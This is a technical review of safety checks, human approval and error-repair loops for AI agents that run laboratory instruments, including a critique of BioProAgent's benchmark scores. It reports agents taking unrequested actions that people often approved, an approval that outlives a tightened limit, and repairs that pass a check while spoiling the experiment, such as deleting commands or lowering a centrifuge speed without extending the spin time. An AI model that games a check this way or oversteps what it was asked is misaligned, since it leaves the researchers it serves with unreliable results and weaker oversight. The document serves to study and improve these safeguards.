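A script with 20 two-way branches has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths, and simulating them all at one second per path would take 12 days. The filter would not need to run every path to check simple limits. If no branch sits inside another, one run with every measurement set to "yes" and one with every measurement set to "no" can cover all 40 sides of the branches. These two runs would catch a fixed setting that is too high on either side. They could still miss a value that becomes excessive only after a particular series of outcomes, such as a voltage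 that rises a little at each "yes" and falls at each "no" until the tenth branch doubles it.

### An approval that outlives its limit

The filter recognises scripts it has already approved by their hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of a file. The following case, with invented numbers, shows what can happen if the operator tightens a limit in the meantime:

- At 9:00 the limit on a generator's amplitude is 0.8. The filter simulates a script that uses 0.7 and approves it.
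- At 11:00 an amplifier is running hot, so the operator lowers the limit to 0.5.
- At 14:00 the agent submits the same script. The filter finds the hash, issues a new token and forwards the call. The hot amplifier receives 0.7.

Single-use tokens do not prevent this error, because the new token rests on an old approval. If the agent had changed anything in the script, even a comment, the hash would have changed and the new simulation would have led to a rejection. The operator can prevent the error by cancelling the stored approval at 11:00, but that is easy to forget while dealing with a hot amplifier.

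### One approval for a whole campaign

A Toronto team separate from the one that built BioProAgent gave an agent wider permission at the start, then checked each request against that permission (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*). The agent chose which samples to analyse by liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The samples came from 28 wells in which chemists had tested different oxidants for making an azo dye.

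A researcher approved the objective, the analytical method, the injection volume, the permitted wells and the maximum number of injections. A separate switch allowed the agent to act. From then on, software compared every submission with the approved plan, confirmed that the sample existed, and checked that the instrument was free. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

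This broader approval suits the task because an injection normally used only 0.2 microlitres, so a bad choice wasted a few minutes of instrument time and hardly any sample. The same arrangement would be much riskier if each step used up a sample.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, out of 465 tool calls of all kinds. Six were repeated calls or requests for wells already in the queue. Two tried to create a campaign that already existed, two came while another session was using the instrument, and one came when the queue was full. The remaining request came before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act, and its refusal is the clearest sign that the boundary worked. The other refusals and deferrals kept the work orderly. None of the 12 requests involved a dangerous setting, so the campaign provides little evidence of how the checks would handle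 one.

The limits were less firm than the design suggests. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted to measure every well, which required raising the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went straight into the database without approval. It was a legitimate change by the person in charge, but an approval system needs a way to handle such changes, or people will bypass it. The agent had also made 11 injections before the campaign began, and these did not count towards the limit.

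Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues did not test the emergency stop during the campaign. It would have refused new submissions but let an injection already in progress finish. They also point out that their software controls which requests reach the instrument but does not check whether the proposed experiment is chemically hazardous.

### Operator confirmation in instrument protocols

A laboratory that buys instruments from several manufacturers would benefit from one common way to ask for permission. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, propose a protocol in which each instrument publishes a signed description of its operations and assigns each one a safety class:

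| Class | Operations | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | emergency stop, abort | always allowed |
| S1 | routine and reversible | no confirmation |
| S2 | costly, hard to reverse, or consuming an irreplaceable sample | an operator's token or a standing policy |
| S3 | hazardous, such as lasers, high voltage or high pressure | a token from a safety authority, and confirmation that the interlocks are closed |

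When an agent requests an S3 operation, the instrument's software holds the task and returns a description of what needs approval. The responsible person signs a token that contains a hash of the exact settings, the names of the instrument and the operation, an expiry time and a single-use number. The software recalculates the hash before it acts, so a token for heating to 60 °C does not authorise heating to 90 °C. It converts units before hashing, so 0.5 millilitres and 500 microlitres give the same hash. By contrast, the Duke filter's stored approvals require a file that is identical character for character.

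Irreversible operations in class S2 do not always need a person to confirm them, because a standing policy can replace the token. The classes also apply to operations rather than materials. If the laboratory puts pipette transfers in S1, an irreplaceable sample gets no protection, but if it puts them in S2 without a standing policy, someone has to confirm every transfer of water. The protocol would work better if the sample could raise the class of an operation. The protocol is still only a specification, and Zhu and colleagues have no experimental results for it.

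Other systems ask for confirmation more often. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes a laboratory agent that may read data freely but needs the user's approval for every operation that changes something. The instrMCP system in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) shows the experimenter a consent dialog before the agent changes an instrument's settings. These rules are simple and don't require classifying operations, but a long run produces many approval requests.

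### What a human approver can judge

A researcher at the bench can judge things that the software has no record of, such as whether anyone asked for the action, whether a colleague is reaching into the robot's workspace, and whether to use the last tube of extract today. A researcher might have caught the microscope agent's unrequested approach to the sample.

The evidence on whether people catch such errors is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 96 of 238 unrequested ones, or 40 per cent. Twelve of them approved the permanent deletion of an old work file. Some of the unrequested actions looked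 helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 participants allowed. Excluding that call, participants allowed 32 per cent of the unrequested actions.

Better information seems to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about an office assistant's requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, often because of something the assistant had done several steps earlier. The laboratory equivalent is the second of two transfers that together overflow a well. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

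| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| the command, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The second row matters most for authorisation tokens. A token can guarantee that the instrument runs exactly the command a person approved, but people who saw the exact command still approved 43 per cent of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two rows is less certain, since the adjusted estimate is compatible with no effect. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and it is unlikely that half of all real requests would be unsafe. Neither study involved laboratory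 staff, who know their equipment and have more to lose from a mistake. The percentages therefore do not transfer to a laboratory, though showing consequences probably helps there too.

For the ion trap, a useful approval prompt would read something like "This releases both ions, and you will have to reload the trap" and show the user's original request beside it. A script's name alone is not enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents, notes that approving a short command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains.

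Both experiments were too short to show much about approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading after many similar requests. There is little direct evidence for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in the company's programming tool. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe. According to a second-hand account by Hyrax, people in a test by Anthropic stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Even if that account is correct, Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative to manual review, and results from programming may not apply to laboratory work.

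Even without fatigue, a person would need almost six hours to review the 631 calibration scripts that the Duke filter approved, at 33 seconds each, the median for the most informative prompt. It makes more sense to have software check numerical limits and people review only the few steps that cannot be undone.

A laboratory can also test whether its approvers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting incorrect proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect, whatever the reviewer decides. In a laboratory, a planted request might name the wrong tube or an unsuitable temperature. If approvers approve these as often as correct requests, the laboratory should not count their approval as a safeguard.

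## How are errors fed back to the model, and when does a repair go wrong?

When a check rejects a program, the model has to repair it using the check's feedback, which may be too vague to identify the fault. With precise feedback, the repaired program usually passes the check, but it may no longer do what the researcher wanted.

### Four kinds of error signal

Consider the overflow program again, which twice adds 200 µL to a well that holds 360 µL, this time in steps 9 and 12. The model could receive any of these signals, starting with the least informative:

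| Signal | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | "This program is not correct." | which step is wrong, and why |
| Violated rule, with location and limit | "Step 12 brings well A1 to 400 µL. The maximum is 360 µL." | which earlier steps contributed |
| Counterexample or simulated trace | "A1 holds 200 µL after step 9 and 400 µL after step 12, so it overflows." | whether the real volumes match |
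| Measurement | "A1 holds 260 µL after step 9. The program expected 200 µL." | where the extra 60 µL came from |

A trace is most useful when the steps that cause a fault are far apart, but a simulation that stops at the first fault reports only that one. In Hsu and colleagues' digital twin, a program with three collisions may therefore need three repairs and four simulated runs. A format checker, by contrast, can list many errors at once.

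A measurement can reveal a fault that no check of the protocol's text could find, such as a well that already contained liquid. But by then the robot has carried out the affected step, so the model can change only the steps that follow.

### CLAIRify and the value of a detailed message

How much detail does a repair need? Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Errors are Useful Prompts*, tested this with CLAIRify, an early system for chemistry robots. It translates written procedures into XDL, a specialised language for describing chemistry experiments. GPT-3, the language model they used, could not write XDL unaided, so the prompt included a description of the language. The loop works as follows:

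1. The model writes an XDL program from the description and the procedure.
2. A verifier, which is ordinary software, checks that the program is well formed, that its actions exist and that each has the right properties. It also checks that the program defines its hardware and reagents and uses only what the laboratory has, if the user has supplied a list.
3. If the verifier finds errors, the model receives the original instructions, its last program and a list of the errors, and writes a new version.
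4. The loop ends when the verifier finds no errors. After ten steps it gives up and reports a failure to the user.

Skreta and colleagues tried four forms of feedback on ten procedures:

| Feedback to the model | Procedures with a valid program |
|---|---|
| its last program and a statement that it was wrong | 0 of 10 |
| the latest errors, without the program | 3 of 10 |
| the errors from all earlier rounds, without the program | 5 of 10 |
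| its last program and the latest errors | 10 of 10 |

Accumulating errors helped, but the model did best when it saw both the faulty program and why it was rejected. The test covered only ten procedures, and newer models may need less help.

In the main test, CLAIRify produced valid programs for 105 of 108 organic syntheses, compared with 92 for SynthReader, an earlier translator based on hand-written rules. Chemists preferred CLAIRify's version in 75 cases and SynthReader's in 13, and considered the other 20 about equal. CLAIRify also translated all 40 procedures from a set of simple household experiments, while SynthReader translated none. The syntheses needed an average of 2.6 checks each, and almost half of the errors were missing properties.

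A valid XDL program can still describe the wrong experiment. Some of CLAIRify's programs reused a vessel without washing it, and others set a temperature of "boiling point". In one published example, the procedure cools a solution of an oxidising agent to 0 °C before adding a second solution drop by drop. CLAIRify's program puts the oxidising agent in vessel V1 but chills V2, which is still empty, and leaves out the instruction to add the second solution drop by drop. A robot following this program would add the second solution to an uncooled oxidising agent. Skreta and colleagues fairly present the program as better than SynthReader's, which contained a single command with a volume of zero. The team did not run the organic syntheses, but its robot carried out three experiments with food ingredients, including making lemonade.

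### When a repair satisfies the check and spoils the experiment

BioProAgent's centrifuge repair has a similar weakness. The model reduced the speed from 25,000 g to 15,000 g but left the duration at 15 minutes.

In a given rotor, the time needed to pellet particles, or collect them at the bottom of the tube, varies inversely with the g-force. The particles move at a speed proportional to the force, and the distance they have to travel stays the same. The effect of a spin therefore depends on force multiplied by time:

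- Original command: 25,000 g × 15 minutes = 375,000 g-minutes
- Repaired command: 15,000 g × 15 minutes = 225,000 g-minutes, or 60 per cent of the original
- Time needed at 15,000 g: 375,000 ÷ 15,000 = 25 minutes

If the original spin was just long enough, the repaired one leaves some particles in the liquid, and they are lost if the robot then discards it. The repaired spin might still work if the original ran much longer than it needed to. The calculation assumes the same tube and liquid, and it does not apply to separations that run until each particle settles at the level of its own density.

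The model replaced 25,000 g with the maximum it had been given, but 25,000 g may never have been the intended speed. Liu and colleagues probably planted the error, and their published example does not include the original speed. If the correct value was 2,500 g and someone had added a zero, the repaired spin would be six times as strong as intended, which might damage living cells or pack them too tightly to separate again.

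The published message is good enough to protect the rotor:

```
[HALT] Speed 25,000g exceeds rotor limit (Max: 15,000g).
```

It is a poor message for protecting the experiment, because it leaves out the purpose of the spin. A better version would be:

```
[HALT] Step 7, centrifuge: 25,000 g exceeds the rotor limit of 15,000 g.
Purpose: pellet the particles. The draft requires 375,000 g-minutes.
At 15,000 g this takes 25 minutes. The program allows 15.
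If 25,000 g was not the intended speed, return to the draft.
```

The model could still ignore the third line, so the verifier should also check that speed multiplied by time reaches 375,000 g-minutes. This check would reject the 15-minute repair and accept a 25-minute one. It only works if the draft records the required value, because the verifier cannot infer a spin's purpose from the centrifuge command.

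Deleting the offending command is an even easier way to satisfy a limit. A program with no commands breaks no device limits, and BioProAgent's formula would pass it because a product with no terms equals 1. Skreta and colleagues guarded against this in their evaluation by counting a program with only empty tags as a failure.

A repair can also go wrong by substitution. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model replaced an unregistered source, `buffer_x`, with `trough_1`. If the trough holds a different reagent, the repair ruins a sample, when the rejection alone would have done no harm.

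One remedy is to compare each repair with the original protocol. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, describe a system that repairs written protocols before translating them into robot code. In slightly simplified notation, its loop is:

`new version = Repair(original, current version, feedback)`

`new feedback = Validate(original, new version)`

The original appears in both lines, so the system compares every version with the same starting point. Without the original, a volume could drift from 200 µL to 180 and then to 160, with each change looking minor. The validation checks whether the repair has fixed the fault and left the rest of the protocol alone. For the centrifuge, a comparison would show a lower speed and an unchanged duration, but someone would still have to recognise that the two are linked.

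### Rechecks, retry limits and when to ask a person

A repair can introduce a new fault elsewhere, so the verifier has to recheck the whole program after each repair. If the model fixes the overflowing well by moving the second transfer to well A2, A2 may overflow instead. Hsu and colleagues saw models fix some errors immediately but misdiagnose others and make changes that did nothing or caused new errors. Liu and colleagues report that Reflexion, an agent that writes comments on its own failures, often inserted apologies into the machine code, which the rule engine could then no longer read.

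A repair can also expose an old fault, so a new error after a repair does not prove that the repair was bad. In one CLAIRify run, the verifier could not process some commands until the model had corrected their tags. It then found that the program used a vessel the laboratory did not have.

Retries need a limit. CLAIRify stops after 10 steps, LabCompiler after 12 revisions and the microscope agent AILA after 20 rounds. If each round fixed 60 per cent of the remaining faulty programs, about 1 per cent would be left after five rounds (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), so further rounds would add little. The real success rate probably falls as the easy faults are fixed, so later retries mostly repeat the same failures. Each retry also adds another chance that an imperfect verifier will accept a bad program.

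A limit is less useful if the agent has no alternative to trying again. Liu and colleagues told the agents they compared with BioProAgent not to give a final answer until validation passed. Their published instructions include no condition for giving up, and ReAct sometimes retried endlessly. A laboratory could have the software stop and ask a person before the limit if:

- the same fault returns after a repair, which is the rule Möller and colleagues use for their flow-chemistry robot
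- the model submits a version that the verifier has already rejected
- the repair depends on a fact the model does not have, such as which trough contains the buffer
- the repair would change a quantity the researcher specified
- an irreversible step has started, so another attempt would use more of the sample

LabCompiler applies the third rule by leaving an ambiguity for a person to resolve when the available evidence is insufficient. It also records each accepted change with the fault it addresses and the evidence for it, which is more useful for the person to review than a finished program.

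### AutoLabs and its self-checks

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) tested a loop in which language models check experimental procedures. The system, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, prepares experiments for the Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses chemicals into arrays of vials. A language model writes the steps in a simple format, and conventional code does most of the translation into the robot's file format, which avoids many of the syntax errors that CLAIRify had to repair.

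AutoLabs has two kinds of self-check. The guided version works through seven narrow questions in turn, such as whether the units are right or whether the heating steps allow enough time. The unguided version gives a model the whole procedure, the conversation with the user and the system's instructions, and prompts it to correct any mistakes. This second check can repeat up to five times.

The five test experiments were calibration samples, battery electrolytes, a one-plate synthesis, a two-plate synthesis, and a two-plate synthesis with timed transfers. Panapitiya and colleagues ran 20 versions of the system ten times each and compared the results with procedures they had written by hand, using an F1 score for the steps and a normalised error for the chemical amounts. If the correct amounts range from 0 to 1,000 µL, a normalised error of 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of 30 µL.

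Guided checks improved the steps more than unguided checks did. The best F1 score, about 0.87, came from a single agent with a reasoning model, calculation tools and guided checks. A team of specialised agents with the same features had the lowest error in amounts, about 0.03. Unguided checks generally improved the amounts more, reducing the error by 37 per cent for a single agent without a reasoning model and by more than 50 per cent for the other agent types.

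Some of that gain may have come from using a stronger model. The unguided checker was always o3-mini, a reasoning model, even when GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, wrote the procedure. Switching the agents to o3-mini reduced the error in amounts by 75 per cent for single agents and 83 per cent for teams. In the electrolyte experiment, for example, non-reasoning models treated a 1 per cent solution of ethylene carbonate as the pure chemical.

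The checks also missed errors they were supposed to find. One guided check covers whether the procedure adds each chemical in as few steps as possible, yet agents with reasoning models still split water additions across several steps, which is inefficient but harmless. A systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved most of the results but overlooked a missing stirring command, as well as caps and stirring rates assigned to the wrong plates. Asking a person helps only if that person knows the answer. When three people without chemistry expertise answered the system's questions, the simple and moderately difficult procedures came out worse than when the software just replied "Please use your best judgment and proceed".

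All these results come from one laboratory, one instrument and five experiments. The scores measure agreement with a written procedure, not the outcome of a chemical reaction, so a valid alternative can score poorly. In the one-plate synthesis, AutoLabs added water and ammonia last, while the reference added them first. When the team changed the reference to match, the average correlation between the two orders rose from 0.61 to 0.93. GPT-4o and o3-mini are now old models, so the comparison between types of check is more useful than the scores.

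### Can models correct themselves without an outside signal?

A model that reviews its own work without new information may repeat the reasoning that produced the mistake. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested self-correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. The methods improved accuracy, especially on complex reasoning tasks, but models already trained to reason gained little and took much longer.

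*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Without outside help, the weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the stronger one. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. This is plausible but hard to confirm because each model was correcting a different set of errors. The models tested also included GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

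The LabCompiler study gives a more current picture of how well models find and repair laboratory errors unaided. Li, Zhou and colleagues planted one error in each of 2,000 biological protocols. The models had to identify the type of error and repair it without hints. Two language models judged the repairs, and experts scored a sample as a check. A full repair earned 100 points and a partial one 50:

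| System | Missing step | Ambiguous instruction | Wrong value or reagent | Inconsistent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3 | 23.7 | 35.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.0 | 26.8 | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9 | 25.3 | 61.2 | 56.2 |
| LabCompiler, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.1 | 30.6 | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| The same, with lessons from earlier repairs | 44.4 | 35.3 | 63.9 | 72.4 |

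Recognising an error was easier than fixing it. Claude Opus 5 correctly identified 78.4 per cent of the missing-step errors, but its repairs scored only 38.9. The low scores for ambiguous instructions are partly due to the test's design. If someone replaces "500 µL" with "an appropriate amount", the protocol may not contain enough information to recover the number. In a laboratory the right response would often be to ask, but the test rewards a repair that matches the original.

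LabCompiler's loop raised DeepSeek's average from 35.9 to 46.9, about the same as the 46.8 scored by Codex, a coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding lessons from earlier repairs raised LabCompiler's average to 54.0. The system had learned these lessons by comparing its repairs of 400 other protocols with the correct versions, so the extra gain depended on correct answers from outside the loop. On 259 real errors in protocols written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, DeepSeek scored 39.5 alone, 45.8 with the loop, and 55.5 with the loop and stored lessons.

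Which model checks the result also seems to matter. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) studied an agent that edits spreadsheets. Separate software recalculates each spreadsheet, and a small model trained for the task compares the result with the request. On 400 tasks, this check rescued six that would have failed. When the large model that had edited the spreadsheet made the comparison instead, it rescued only two. The numbers are small and come from a company testing its own product, but they suggest that a model may be poor at judging its own mistakes, even with an outside calculation.

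Dastidar also gives a formula for the chance that a step is correct after a check and repair:

`p′ = p(1 − f·b) + (1 − p)·c·r`

Here, p is the chance that the step was initially correct, c is the chance that the check catches an error, and r is the chance that the repair then works. The check wrongly flags a correct step with probability f, and the unnecessary repair breaks it with probability b. In the spreadsheet test, c was about 0.20 and r about 0.75, and Dastidar found no correct results that the loop had broken.

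Suppose p is 0.95, the check wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct steps, and the model then breaks a quarter of those. With the same c and r, the chance of a correct step falls from 95 to about 94.6 per cent, so the laboratory would do slightly better without the loop. A simple check against accurate device limits rarely flags a correct step, but a language model told to look for mistakes may report some in a correct protocol.

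## What do the benchmark results of the original system show?

BioProAgent's best-known result is a physical compliance score of 0.956, compared with 0.210 for ReAct, an agent loop that doesn't force a check before acting. Liu and colleagues obtained both scores in simulation. Software compared the agents' programs with device rules and reference code, and language models judged what the software could not. The researchers acknowledge that the tests left out the physical randomness of a real laboratory.

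The tasks extend *BioProBench*, a benchmark based on 27,000 human-written biology protocols. The same Peking University group built the benchmark and the agent.

| Test | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 160 protocols from 15 fields of biology | write a protocol in ordinary language |
| Coding | 41 synthetic-biology experiments | turn a draft into machine code |
| Long protocols | 9 protocols with 547 steps in total | plan and code a whole workflow of 16 to 238 steps |
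| Error correction | 30 programs with planted errors | find and repair the error |

Ten of the 30 faulty programs name materials that are not in the registry, ten exceed a physical limit, and ten have steps in an impossible order.

Liu and colleagues compared BioProAgent with three general agents: ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT (an early agent that plans its own subtasks). All four ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and had the same tools, including the rule engine and the repair tool. They also tested some models by direct prompting, in which the model simply writes the answer. They tested Biomni, a specialised biomedical agent, only on drafting.

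### How the compliance score works

The rule engine counts halting errors, H, and warnings, W, in each program:

`compliance = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × H − 0.05 × W)`

A program with one halting error and two warnings scores 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Five halting errors bring the score to zero, and additional errors do not lower it further.

This score is much more lenient than BioProAgent's own gate, which rejects a program for a single violation. A program that would overload a rotor but is otherwise faultless scores 0.8.

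BioProAgent's average of 0.956 is also lower than expected from a system that blocks every violation. Across 41 programs, the lost points total about 1.8, equivalent to at least nine halting errors, 36 warnings or some mixture. If all were warnings, the interlock may have worked as intended and let minor problems through, but any halting error would mean that the benchmark scored a program the gate should have held back. Liu and colleagues do not report the two counts separately.

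BioProAgent checked and repaired its programs with the same rule engine that graded them, so a limit missing from the registry would be missing from both the check and the grade.

### Direct prompting had the highest compliance

The coding test gave these results:

| System | Compliance | Parameter accuracy | Overall code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 0.995 | 0.295 | 0.590 |
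| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly | 0.996 | 0.287 | 0.576 |
| ReAct | 0.210 | 0.103 | 0.038 |
| Reflexion | 0.534 | 0.403 | 0.278 |
| AutoGPT | 0.911 | 0.468 | 0.540 |
| BioProAgent | 0.956 | 0.610 | 0.653 |

A language model scores parameter accuracy by checking the program's operations, values and fields against a reference. The overall score combines accuracy, compliance, the order of operations and valid device names, then multiplies the result by a score for correct formatting.

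The models with no loop broke the fewest rules. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' simple, conservative code, which is plausible because a program with fewer operations has fewer chances to exceed a limit. A high compliance score is therefore weak evidence that a program is useful, whether it comes from BioProAgent or another system.

BioProAgent's clearer advantage is in parameter accuracy, where its score of 0.610 is more than twice that of the same model prompted directly. That score is still low for work that cannot be undone.

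The paper's abstract compares BioProAgent with ReAct, the weakest system in the table. But AutoGPT, which had the same tools and model as ReAct, scored 0.911, only 0.045 below BioProAgent.

### Missing programs may have counted as unsafe ones

In the error-correction test, a repair counted as successful if compliance rose above 0.8, which means no halting errors and at most three warnings. BioProAgent successfully repaired 27 of the 30 programs (90 per cent), while the three general agents repaired none. The paper's introduction gives BioProAgent's rate as 88.7 per cent, which is impossible with 30 programs. Compliance after repair averaged 0.970 for physical limits, 0.935 for unregistered materials and 0.870 for steps in the wrong order.

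The general agents' average compliance was exactly zero, which is strange because the faulty programs scored 0.782 before repair. An agent that returned every program unchanged would have scored higher than all three. Each agent would have had to introduce enough errors to leave all 30 programs with the equivalent of at least five halting errors for the formula to give zero.

More likely, the agents returned nothing usable and the benchmark gave missing or unreadable programs a zero. In the failure logs, most of ReAct's failed runs ended with empty output, and Reflexion often added apologies that made its code unreadable. The same scoring may explain much of ReAct's 0.210 in the coding test. Liu and colleagues call that result a catastrophic safety failure, but empty output can't damage equipment. The general agents were unreliable, but these scores don't show how often they would have sent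 a dangerous command.

The researchers then tested whether ReAct failed only because it stopped too early. They built a variant called Oracle-ReAct, which could not finish until the rule engine accepted its program. It corrected none of the 30 programs and got stuck in an endless loop every time. Requiring the rule engine's approval therefore doesn't by itself enable the agent to fix its program. But when equipment can be damaged, an endless loop before the run is a fairly safe failure, because the faulty program never reaches the hardware.

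Liu and colleagues attribute the loops to large, broken programs filling the model's context, which BioProAgent avoids by using short references to stored data. This may be right, but the general agents were also instructed to pass data by short references, such as `$machine_code`, for the same reason. The test doesn't show whether the agents failed to follow these instructions or looped for another reason.

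### The success rates do not match their definition

Liu and colleagues report that BioProAgent succeeded every time on the nine long protocols. Their formula for success requires a compliance score of exactly 1 and an overall code score above a threshold. The average compliance should therefore be 1, but they report 0.950.

The other agents' results have the same problem. If 88.9 per cent of ReAct's protocols had perfect compliance, its average compliance score would be at least 0.889, even if the rest scored zero.

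| System | Reported success | Lowest possible average compliance | Reported average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioProAgent | 100% | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| ReAct | 88.9% | 0.889 | 0.217 |
| AutoGPT | 66.7% | 0.667 | 0.644 |
| Reflexion | 33.3% | 0.333 | 0.000 |

The reported rates must therefore measure something else, probably whether the agent finished the task. Liu and colleagues call ReAct's figure a "task completion rate". If that is what the rates measure, BioProAgent finished nine protocols and ReAct finished eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The project website nevertheless advertises a "100% Success Rate".

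The researchers argue that nine protocols are a larger sample than they seem, because they contain 547 steps and one mistake can ruin everything after it. They calculate that an agent with 95 per cent accuracy per step would have about a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of completing the longest protocol without error (0.95²³⁸). The arithmetic is correct, but BioProAgent did not get all 547 steps right. Its compliance score is equivalent to nine warnings across the nine protocols, or to two halting errors and one warning, and its parameter accuracy was 0.718.

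BioProAgent's accuracy is still the best evidence for it on long protocols, since AutoGPT scored 0.409 and ReAct 0.114. The compliance scores are less convincing. If AutoGPT's three unfinished protocols were scored as zero, the six it finished averaged 0.966, slightly better than BioProAgent.

BioProAgent also used 82 per cent fewer tokens than AutoGPT on these tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to short references, but in their published log of the metabolomics task, BioProAgent used fewer tokens because it took fewer steps. It used 10,329 tokens in 8 steps, while AutoGPT used 59,278 in 45 steps, mostly on repeated searches. Both averaged about 1,300 tokens per step.

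### Drafting and clarifying questions

The drafting test is the largest of the four. Gemini 3 Flash graded each protocol on its critical steps, parameters, controls, biosafety and fit with the objective. BioProAgent scored 0.591, ReAct 0.455 and Biomni 0.342. Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly, scored 0.322. BioProAgent's lead over the general agents is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Liu and colleagues did not report significance tests for the other three sets of tasks.

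Much of this lead may come from asking questions. When the researchers removed the tool for clarifying unclear requests, BioProAgent's drafting score fell to 0.403, below all three general agents. Removing the scientific and physical checks lowered the score only to 0.563. In the metabolomics log, the clarification tool supplied the sample volume and the kit's identifier, which an agent that doesn't ask would have to guess. The general agents had this tool too, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often those agents used it.

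A language model may grade a copy of itself too generously, so the researchers had GPT-4o and Kimi K2 regrade the protocols from four versions of BioProAgent. Both ranked the versions in the same order as Gemini had. This agreement supports the comparisons between versions, but the two models did not regrade the competing systems.

### Why removing the controller did more damage than removing the checks

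The researchers removed one part of BioProAgent at a time and repeated the tests, a method called ablation:

| Version | Drafting score | Compliance in coding | Code score on long protocols | Compliance after error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.591 | 0.956 | 0.668 | 0.925 |
| Without the finite state machine | 0.262 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.782 |
| Without the two checks | 0.563 | 0.902 | 0.648 | 0.782 |
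| Without background knowledge | 0.561 | 0.889 | 0.657 | not reported |
| Without clarifying questions | 0.403 | not reported | 0.632 | not reported |

Removing the finite state machine disables more than the safety checks, because it also moves the work from draft to code. The code score on long protocols fell to zero, which suggests that the system rarely or never produced a valid program. The coding compliance score of 0.049 probably also reflects many missing programs.

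Removing the two checks lowered compliance by 0.054, slightly less than the 0.067 drop from removing the background knowledge. The controller still moved the work forward without the checks, and the system still delivered programs. Gemini 3 Flash seldom broke a device limit, so the checks had few errors to catch.

The error-correction test shows more clearly what the checks contribute, because every program starts with a fault. Removing either the controller or the checks lowered compliance to 0.782, the score of the unrepaired programs. Repair needs both, because the check finds the fault and the controller sends the program back. A laboratory therefore still needs verification, despite the large difference in the coding test. Most of the programs in that test would have passed without verification, but an interlock is there to catch the few that would not.

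Liu and colleagues removed the scientific and physical checks together, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

### Reasoning models with and without the loop

Would a stronger model make the loop unnecessary? Liu and colleagues tried two reasoning models, which generate long intermediate working before they answer. They prompted each model directly, then ran it inside BioProAgent:

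| System | Long protocols completed | Parameter accuracy on long protocols | Errors corrected | Average time per correction task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, direct | 9 of 9 | 0.414 | 28 of 30 | 196 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro Think, direct | 9 of 9 | 0.439 | 22 of 30 | 81 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think in the loop | 5 of 9 | 0.366 | 28 of 30 | 1,313 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro Think in the loop | 4 of 9 | 0.256 | 27 of 30 | 316 s |
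| Gemini 3 Flash in the loop | 9 of 9 | 0.718 | 27 of 30 | 128 s |

DeepSeek corrected 28 of the 30 programs (93.3 per cent) without the loop, and Gemini 3 Flash corrected 27 (90 per cent) inside it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 79 to 98 per cent for DeepSeek and 74 to 97 per cent for Flash, so the test is too small to show which performed better. DeepSeek corrected no more programs in the loop and took almost seven times as long. Gemini 3 Pro corrected five more programs in the loop than without it, which may be a real improvement but could also be chance.

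The table has no result for Gemini 3 Flash prompted directly, so readers can't tell how many of the 27 corrections Flash would have made on its own.

A correction rate also doesn't show what happens to the programs that remain wrong. Direct prompting has no gate, so the two programs DeepSeek failed to correct would go to the equipment unless something else stopped them. The rule engine should block the three programs that BioProAgent failed to correct. This is a good reason to keep the gate even if a model repairs errors just as well without it.

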